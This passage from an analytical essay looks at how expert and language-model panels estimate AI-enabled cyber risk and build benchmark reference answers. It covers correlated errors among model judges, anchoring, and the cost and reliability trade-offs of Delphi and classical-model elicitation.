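| Product, if the errors are independent | 66 | 5,100 | 77 |

Independent errors partly cancel. If each quantity is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the ratios in the last column combine as

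(ln R)² = (ln 40)² + (ln 6.7)² + (ln 3.6)² ≈ 13.6 + 3.6 + 1.6 = 18.8

so ln R is about 4.34 and R is about 77. The errors in a real model are probably somewhere between independent and fully aligned.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the number of groups. If the analyst knew that number exactly, the ratio would fall from 77 to about 10, while knowing the first-stage chance exactly would reduce it only to 63. (In the full models, no single factor dominated in this way.)

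Organizers could ask experts for the total damage directly instead of multiplying their answers to narrower questions. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion of the method on the forum LessWrong, argues that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, but acknowledges that the multiplication may cancel out this advantage. Organizers could also ask for both and have each expert explain any large difference between the direct estimate and the multiplied one.

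### Anchoring on the baseline

Both studies gave experts a baseline before asking for estimates. In the pilot, one expert's first estimate for the second puzzle was 25.1%, which makes sense only as a tiny adjustment to the 25% baseline. Adjusting a baseline is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of AI, but any error in the baseline carries over into the estimate.

The ransomware baselines are rough. Three calculations of attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues chose 200. They estimated the number of groups at 10 by multiplying about 700 ransomware gangs, large and small, by four assumed shares. One specialist reviewed the whole model, and the researchers acknowledge that showing a reviewer finished numbers can bias the review.

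Organizers could measure how much a panel anchors on its baseline by giving half the experts a different but plausible one. If a baseline ten points lower also lowers the final estimates by about ten points, the experts are estimating an increase over the baseline, and the organizers should report their answers as increases.

### Untested experts and aging estimates

Both studies gave their experts equal weight, and neither describes any calibration questions. Good ones would be hard to find, because there are no data linking puzzle scores to successful crimes. The closest option is to have experts predict the results of the experiments with and without AI that the pilot recommends, before those results are published. But these experiments are expensive, some would be impossible to run realistically, and they can test only existing models.

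The experts, by contrast, had to judge AI models they had never used. According to the pilot paper, leading models rarely solved puzzles above 32 minutes in late 2024 tests, so four of the five puzzles described a model that nobody on the panel could have tried. Security expertise helps only partly in judging such models, and few people know both security and AI well.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, has experts estimate risk at several levels of AI ability. The estimates stay useful longer because an analyst can look up a new model's level instead of reconvening the panel. But models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the ransomware study's other benchmark, one model solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The researchers added up these ranks and counted the model as able to solve the 14 easiest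 tasks, though another rule could have placed it much higher or lower.

The scale also can't measure further improvement once models solve every puzzle on it. The baselines become outdated even if AI doesn't improve, because ransom payments change from year to year and defenders adapt, which the ransomware model leaves out.

### Newer panels

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines historical cases with a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters. It separates criminals' ability to launch a destructive worm from their willingness to do so, which is useful because a benchmark score is evidence only about ability.

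Other panels ask much broader questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Because the risks overlap, the experts may think the overall chance is much lower, so organizers should ask for that estimate directly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also shows the experts' probability distributions for the severity of harm, which preserve more of their uncertainty than a ranking does.

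The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about events that can eventually be checked. Its median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index would determine the outcome, but it also relies largely on experts' ratings.

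## Language models as panelists

The ransomware panel covered one of nine types of attack, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed using simulated experts more widely, within a structured process such as Delphi, to supplement or even replace scarce human experts. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz built and tested such a panel in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

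The panel consists of five copies of one language model, each instructed to answer as a different expert. For cyber questions, the personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five get the same evidence, and each gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarizes the spread and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a value. The panelists then revise or confirm their estimates. The final answer is the mean, or the median if the quantity is very skewed. If the panelists gave percentiles, it is an equally weighted pool. People's only tasks are to write the question and assemble the evidence.

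Nobody can observe the quantities a panel of language models is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz set two conditions for trusting it. The panel must be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates must respond to relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, since human experts can be wrong too.

### Predicting benchmark results

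The known answers came from three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate and had the panel predict it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the visible results would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

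When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation dropped to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlations are probably negative because of how the test is set up. If n results add up to S and the hidden one is x, the average of the others is (S − x)/(n − 1), which falls as x rises. A panel that has no other information and guesses near that average will therefore tend to guess low when the hidden result is high.

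Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the panel's accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The panel relied mainly on knowing how capable each AI model is. One panelist put GPT-4o at about 30% because it is weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet and stronger than o3-mini. That reasoning is sensible, but it is little evidence of whether the panel can estimate how many criminal groups will start using AI.

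Memorized results don't explain the accuracy. When asked to recall Cybench results without any context, the two models missed by 19 and 13 points. A bigger worry is that some of the descriptions given to the panel hint at the answer. The one for Claude 4 Opus mentions its "higher success rate", which would help a panel that had to predict that rate. The accuracy test also used only one round of answers, so it provides no evidence that the mediator's feedback helps.

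The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panelists were not asked for 90% ranges, so there is no exact target, but ranges that miss the true value more than half the time are too narrow to represent uncertainty.

### Re-running the human panels

On the five Cybench puzzles from the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 points from those of Group A, the more pessimistic of the two human groups. The groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were more pessimistic than either group's. GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A is weak support for its estimates because nobody knows which group was right.

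In the ransomware study, both models' estimates stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table gives the final medians for the highest level of AI ability.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

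The two models' answers imply totals that differ by a factor of 19. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because the same limits on growth appear in both, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

The reasons were more useful for a question about ransoms. The worksheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and the average payment as $550,000. Because the risk model has a separate stage for getting paid, the intended starting point was $550,000, and the human experts used it. But the question asked for the average over all successful attacks, and four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text they produce before answering. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, all ten panelists started within 6% of $550,000.

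Human panels can rarely be repeated so easily, and the ice-sheet and malware organizers had to drop experts who had misread a question. But the researchers investigated this question because the models disagreed with the humans. They would probably have missed a misreading that brought the models' answers closer to the humans'.

Feedback also made one Claude panelist's answer to the same question worse. The panelist had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, the panelist moved to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". By the earlier formula for revisions, it gave its own answer a weight of only 0.07. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of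 payment.

In the original ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Steve Barrett and colleagues had already simulated a panel on this scenario, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its counts and amounts were up to 70% lower. Its estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the humans' estimate. The same misreading may explain the largest gaps, since multiplying a ransom by a 30% payment rate makes it exactly 70% too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models also rated security risks lower than senior and specialist experts did. Claude Opus 4.1 erred in the other direction, if it erred at all, so analysts can't simply scale up every model's estimates.

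The ice-sheet re-run was less successful. *Scalable Delphi* describes the models as close to the human medians in the near term, but for 2050 with strong warming, both models estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise at about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study came out before the models' training data ended, so its results may even have been in that data.

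The researchers then added observations made since 2018. In these, the ice sheets contributed 0.1 to 0.2 mm more than the earlier trend, which was within the margins of error. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 under strong warming dropped from 118 to 94 cm. Lower estimates make sense if ice loss isn't accelerating, but a few years of unremarkable data hardly justify cutting a forecast for 2300 by 24 cm. The researchers don't claim that the size of the change is right.

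### Five personas on one model

In the first round of the ransomware re-run, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question. After the mediator's summary, they differed by 0.5 points. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after.

Replacing the underlying model would move a panelist's answer about nine times as far as replacing the persona, but someone who saw only one of these panels would conclude that five experts were almost unanimous. Feedback mostly removed the little variety the personas had provided. It couldn't close the gap between models because each panel saw only its own summary. When the researchers replaced the five specialists in the malware re-run with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points.

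The models also cite the feedback far more than people do: about half of their written reasons mention the panel's average or the summary, compared with under 1% of the human experts' reasons. Half of the models' reasons come from the first round, before there is any feedback, so nearly all their second-round reasons probably mention it. The human experts also moved toward the average but rarely mentioned it, so this difference may overstate how much more the models conform. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between different models, which seems right.

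### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies should help, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The reference answer for each pair was the majority label from a hundred people. By the formula for correlated errors, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Methods that weight the judges, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of such gaps.

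The human annotators had also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. They still reduce the variety of the panel.

Newer models are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding judges whose errors are more independent helps only if those judges are accurate enough. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three models alone.

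Similar models on a panel can miss the same points, and free-text answers can reveal this. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how four models and a panel of experts assessed 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. The models' answers overlapped with each other significantly more than the experts' did. Each model's answers were about as similar to an expert's as the experts' were to each other's, and often combined points that different experts had raised. But on questions about methods, the models tended to leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough. Three experts with different interests are more likely to include points that the others leave out.

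When models disagree, the reason can be informative. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models place Middle Eastern parties on political scales. Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.86, but the models split over whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew Syria's government and then replaced it, is for or against "the regime". Five placed it near −10 and four near +8. They agreed on the facts but took "the regime" to mean different governments. Gara also notes that the high alpha can't rule out a shared bias, and that giving one model the source documents changed its ratings more than switching to another model did.

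### The Thai bar examiners

A panel of models can also reproduce only one side of a legitimate dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essay answers. All the graders had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

Three of the essays reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules don't specify whether such reasoning is unusable (0 to 1 point out of 10) or good (7 to 8 points). One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these essays an average of at least 5 points, near the majority's range, and three gave averages between the strict examiner's scores and the majority's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's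 average was close to the strict examiner's, and even it gave one of the essays 5.5.

Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79, so the models were hardly more consistent on ordinary answers. Their overall agreement was higher because they had no strict dissenter. Some models didn't fully share the majority's view either. On one essay, the three leading models gave 5.5 or 6 points and called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the ones the two camps had chosen.

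Three disputed essays on one question and a single strict examiner are too little evidence to show how common that reading is among Thai examiners. If a third of them share it, the chance that none of 26 independent graders would share it is about 1 in 38,000. But if the 26 models are so similar that they are equivalent to only two independent graders, the chance is 44%. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a special bias toward majority views than it would be if the models were independent.

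Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that developers usually choose the model judge that agrees best with a human panel. This favors the majority's reading where the rules don't settle the question. A benchmark built this way would never penalize a model for leaving out the decisive section, although one of three qualified examiners would have failed it for that omission.

### When models set the standard for models

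A reference answer from language models gives an advantage to any model that makes the same mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no questions and its reference answers are wrong 10% of the time. One model under test is also wrong 10% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with those in the reference, as among the three frontier judges. The chance that both are wrong is

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

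Suppose a model and the reference are each right on 90% of two-answer questions, and both are right on 86%. They are then both wrong on 6%, so the model scores 92%. A second model is right on 99% of questions, and its errors are independent of the reference's. It matches the reference on 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 89% of questions, so it ranks below the first model even though the first makes ten times as many errors.

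Human reference answers can also share a model's mistakes, since models learn from human writing and can pick up human misconceptions. But a model is likely to share more mistakes with another model than with a specialist who draws on experience with patients or court cases. On value questions, a panel of economists can report how economists divide over immigration, but a panel of models represents no group of people. Using it to judge whether another model's answer is neutral would define neutrality as whatever leaning the models share.

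Circularity does little harm where an outside check can catch the errors. In the audit of MedCalc-Bench, an AI model proposed new labels, but physicians then recalculated a sample without seeing those labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. A few examples can also help correct a model's use of a scale. In data from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for replacing human annotators, people gave 88% of summaries the top mark for fluency, while Gemini Pro gave it to none. With four examples in its instructions, the model gave it to 62%. These methods don't work on questions where the trusted examples would themselves be a matter of opinion.

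### People and models together

Many designs leave the final decision to people. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarizes evidence and answers the questionnaire as an extra respondent. A small panel of senior experts rates each item and gives reasons, and a human facilitator decides what counts as consensus.

In a first test, Gemini reproduced 38 of 40 conclusions from six published consensus documents, according to the results section (84% of 32, according to the discussion section). The researchers allowed it to use only evidence that predated each document. But Gemini was probably trained on those documents, and the restriction can't remove what it learned in training.

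The second test is more convincing because it used new human answers. Six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. The specialists also often gave reasons based on experience or practicality, which Gemini never did.

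Six experts used the full method to write advice on endurance training and reached consensus on 132 of 143 items. In a similar study of strength training, all 159 items reached some form of consensus, but only 60 reached "strong" consensus. Another 94 were "conditional", meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible. Neither study had a comparison panel working without AI, so these figures don't show what Gemini contributed.

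Letting a model answer first creates a risk of anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. They were more confident than annotators without suggestions, but no faster. Models also scored much higher against these assisted labels than against independent human labels. Barrett and colleagues had one security expert review all the values from their simulated panel. Such a review can catch absurd numbers but is open to the same anchoring. It is safer to have people answer first and then use the model to look for problems in their answers, such as a study they may have missed.

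Models can also screen items, so that people judge only those on which the models disagree. In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 29 of those. Reviewers who looked only at disputed items would miss these 29 errors. The remedy is to have people also label a random sample of the unanimous items, without seeing the models' answer. A sample of 50 would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one error.

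## What panels cost

In the late 1980s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked outside experts to help estimate the risk of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. The resulting report, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, used seven panels of 3 to 10 experts. Six covered 20 technical issues between them, such as how much pressure a containment building can withstand.

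This was the commission's second attempt. The first relied mostly on in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers criticized it strongly. According to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, the second produced about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 experts, or roughly 25 each. (*Scalable Delphi* puts the number of experts at several hundred, which doesn't fit seven panels of at most ten.)

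The experts first heard presentations on the issues, often for several days. They then had one to four months to search for evidence, run calculations and prepare their own analyses. The panels met again to discuss methods, but not the experts' estimates. Finally, two staff members usually interviewed each expert separately, so each hour of interviewing took two hours of staff time. The first draft of the report appeared in February 1987 and the final version in December 1990. If each expert spent 20 working days on the study, which is only a guess, the panels took 6,400 expert hours. At $200 an hour, that time would cost about $1.3 million today.

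The commission weighted the experts equally, which saved it the work of setting weights with calibration questions. But it had to pay for a second elicitation because the first wasn't formal enough. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) reports that the commission responded to the peer reviews by dividing the process into nine defined steps.

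### Smaller studies

A typical Delphi study needs far fewer hours but still takes months. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote a 1964 RAND Delphi forecast, estimates in a handbook chapter on the method that one round can easily take three weeks. Three rounds take at least three to four months, including preparation and analysis. Most of that time is spent waiting for replies, so paying panelists more won't necessarily shorten it.

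Collecting the answers for a classical-model study can take a day or two, but preparing the study takes longer. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions and at least a one-day workshop for up to 35 target questions, a rule they base on experience rather than experiments. They also recommend a trial run with one or two specialists. Hemming and colleagues say at least two people who know the subject should review the calibration questions. The 22 ice-sheet experts each spent six to eight hours answering, or 132 to 176 hours in total, not counting travel or the second day.

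If each judgment took two minutes, the 60,896 judgments by HealthBench's physicians would take about 2,030 hours and cost about $406,000 at $200 an hour. ClinConsensus needed 165,000 judgments to compare its two physician groups, but each physician judged a reply on 30 criteria at once. At ten minutes per reply, those 5,500 gradings would take about 917 hours and cost about $183,000 at the same rate. Both totals depend heavily on the assumed minutes, but they suggest that a builder can save a lot by having a physician apply many criteria after reading a reply once.

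### A budget for 500 questions

Suppose a benchmark builder needs reference answers to 500 medical questions and pays experts $200 an hour. That is a cautious assumption, since *Scalable Delphi* says experts may charge several hundred dollars. The budget also assumes that:

- an expert needs 4 minutes to label an item
- two raters disagree on 22.5% of items, as HealthBench's physicians did, and a third expert needs 10 minutes to settle each dispute
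- a Delphi panelist needs 2 more minutes per item in the second round
- an expert in a classical-model panel needs 10 minutes to give three percentiles, which is about the pace of Hanea and Nane's one-day workshop
- specialists spend 4 hours writing and checking each of 15 calibration questions.

| Design | Expert time | Hours | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters, majority vote | 500 × 3 × 4 min | 100 | $20,000 |
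| Two raters, a third settles disputes | 500 × 2 × 4 min + 113 × 10 min | 86 | $17,100 |
| Two-round Delphi, ten panelists | 500 × 10 × (4 + 2) min | 500 | $100,000 |
| Classical model, ten experts | 515 × 10 × 10 min + 15 × 4 h | 918 | $183,700 |

Adjudication takes less expert time than a third rater as long as the first two raters disagree on fewer than 40% of items. Adjudicating a disputed item takes 10 minutes and a third rating takes 4 minutes per item, so the total time is the same when 40% of items are disputed. Adjudication would lose this advantage if all three experts had to meet to discuss each dispute.

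The classical-model estimate is the least certain. If the experts worked at 5 minutes per question, closer to the pace of the ice-sheet panel, the total would fall to 489 hours and $97,800. Using the classical model would also require all 500 questions to have numerical answers.

Organizers' time costs less than the experts' fees. If recruiting and instructing the experts takes 40 hours and summarizing the Delphi panel's reasons takes 10 minutes per question, the organizers work about 123 hours. At $100 an hour, this adds $12,300 to the $100,000 in fees.

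### Diminishing returns

Ten raters cost more than three times as much as three, but they don't make the answers three times as good. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how reliability grows with the number of raters. Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels.

Suppose a fraction r of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences between items that all raters see in the same way, and the remaining 1 − r is that rater's own error. Averaging k independent raters keeps the shared part and divides the individual part by k. The shared fraction of the variance is then

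r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The table uses r = 0.4 and the fee from the budget above, about $6,700 for each rater who labels all 500 items.

| Raters | Calculation | Reliability | Gain per added rater | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 / 1 | 0.40 | – | $6,700 |
| 3 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.13 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 2.0 / 2.6 | 0.77 | 0.05 | $33,300 |
| 10 | 4.0 / 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.02 | $66,700 |

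Going from one rater to three costs $13,300 and adds 0.27 to reliability, while going from five to ten costs $33,300 and adds only 0.10. Hemming and colleagues report that groups of 5 to 12 typically improve judgments, with diminishing returns beyond that.

The formula counts all the variance that raters share as reliable, including variance from shared mistakes. Suppose half of the shared variance comes from a misconception that all the physicians learned in training. With ten raters, reliability is still 0.87, but only 0.2/0.46, or 43%, of the variance in their average reflects the truth. Adding more raters can't raise that share above 50%.

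An organizer should apply the formula only to a Delphi panel's first-round answers, because feedback raises r even if nobody has learned anything.

### Dropout and fatigue

The Delphi budget is based on all ten panelists finishing. Gordon expects 35% to 75% of the people invited to accept, and 40% to 75% of participants to return a questionnaire. If 75% accept and 75% respond in each of two rounds, an organizer needs 24 invitations and 18 recruits to end up with ten panelists. At the low end of both ranges, the organizer needs 180 invitations and 63 recruits.

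Paying 13 people for the first round to keep ten for the second adds 100 hours, or $20,000. Dropout can also change the result. Suppose 14 of 20 panelists (70%) support a statement, which is below the usual threshold of 75%. If four of the six opponents leave before the next round, support rises to 14 of 16, or 88%, although nobody has changed their mind. Those who disagree may well be the most likely to leave, since they also have to write justifications. A panel should therefore report how the people who left had voted.

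Experts who stay on a panel get tired. In the budget, each Delphi panelist works for 50 hours and each classical-model expert for about 86. Hanea and Nane note that fatigue affects concentration toward the end of a session, which is one argument for mixing calibration questions with target questions. If all the calibration questions come first, the weights measure how well experts judge when they are fresh, but the experts may be exhausted by the time they answer the target questions.

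The builder could instead recruit 50 panelists and give each group of ten a fifth of the questions. The total fees stay the same and each person works for only 10 hours, but one group may be stricter than another. To detect this, all five groups can judge the same 20 questions, which adds 80 hours and $16,000.

### Renewing the key

Medical knowledge changes, so some of the answers will become wrong. If a tenth of them go out of date each year, three raters can relabel those 50 questions in 10 hours, for $2,000. Finding the outdated answers costs almost as much, since an expert who spends one minute on each of the 500 questions needs more than eight hours. A builder can reduce this cost by recording which guideline or study each answer depends on and checking only the answers whose source has changed. Relabeling the 50 questions with the ten-person Delphi panel would cost $10,000 and take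 another few months, and some of the original panelists would probably decline.

A new panel can also change the answers for reasons other than new knowledge. Kotra and colleagues describe two large studies of earthquake risk at American reactor sites, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the power industry's research institute. Both used expert judgment and essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. A later review attributed the difference mainly to how each study combined its experts' answers. The Livermore team then questioned its experts again to improve its estimates of uncertainty.

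When builders renew an answer key, they should keep the old rule for combining panelists' answers, or apply both the old and new rules to the new judgments. They should also save the models' original responses. Without those responses, nobody can tell whether a model's score rose because the model improved or because the key changed.

### AI-assisted revision

Language models might reduce some of these costs. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panelists agreed with it.

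In one group, human reviewers rewrote the statements that had failed in the first round. In the other, an AI system read the panelists' comments, summarized the supporting papers, retrieved relevant passages and drafted new versions of them with citations. Two researchers checked its work before the panelists saw it.

| Revision | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Failed statements that the revision recovered |
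|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 |
| AI-assisted | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 |

The two methods recovered similar shares of the failed statements, 73% in the AI-assisted group and 75% in the human group. The AI-assisted group improved by more percentage points, 39 against 21, because it had more failed statements to recover. The trial included too few statements to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

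The trial's organizers did not record turnaround time, reviewers' workload or cost, so the paper has no measurements to support its statements that AI "accelerated revision" and substantially reduced manual work. Any savings would also have been limited to the redrafting, because panelists in both groups rated the same statements and had the same two weeks to do it. In the 500-question budget, even an AI system that wrote all the summaries for free would save only 83 hours of organizers' time, and the panelists would still work 500 hours.

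The quality of the revisions is also uncertain. The checkers found none of the AI-assisted revisions inaccurate, and only four comments led to small changes in wording. But a higher pass rate doesn't show that the statements improved, since making a claim vaguer can often win agreement. Agreement on a few complex statements about long-term regulation and public acceptance fell slightly after the AI revision. Agreement on one statement about safety monitoring rose from 7 of 16 votes to 12 of 16, exactly the threshold, but nine of the group's 25 panelists hadn't voted on it.

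### Spending more where it matters

The nuclear regulators reserved panels for quantities that were very uncertain, important to the overall risk and not covered by widely accepted data. Project staff and other specialists estimated many of the other uncertain quantities. The panels could add or drop issues.

A benchmark builder can start by removing questions that someone can answer by looking something up or doing a calculation. If 100 of the 500 questions are like this, leaving them out saves $20,000 on the Delphi panel and probably gives better answers. Kotra and colleagues likewise insist that expert elicitation is no substitute for data that an applicant could reasonably obtain.

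If all 500 questions do need judgment, the builder could divide the work like this:

| Step | Expert time | Hours | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters label everything | 500 × 2 × 4 min | 66.7 | $13,300 |
| Three more raters label disputed items | 113 × 3 × 4 min | 22.6 | $4,500 |
| Ten-person, two-round Delphi on the 50 most consequential items | 50 × 10 × 6 min | 50.0 | $10,000 |
| A new expert checks 50 undisputed items without seeing the labels | 50 × 4 min | 3.3 | $700 |
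| Total | | 142.6 | $28,500 |

This costs $8,500 more than a simple majority vote but less than a third as much as a Delphi on all 500 questions. The consequential items might be those where a wrong reference answer would reward advice that could kill someone, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until morning. The builder should choose them before seeing any labels and include items where the first two raters agree, because both may have made the same dangerous mistake.

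More raters aren't always worth paying for, even on disputed items. Gordon points out that when experts disagree about a number in a quantitative model, an analyst can run the model with the extreme values to see whether the disagreement matters. Similarly, a benchmark builder can score the AI models with the disputed items decided one way and then the other. If a developer would make the same decision about a model in every case, the builder can publish the disagreement and spend the money on other questions.
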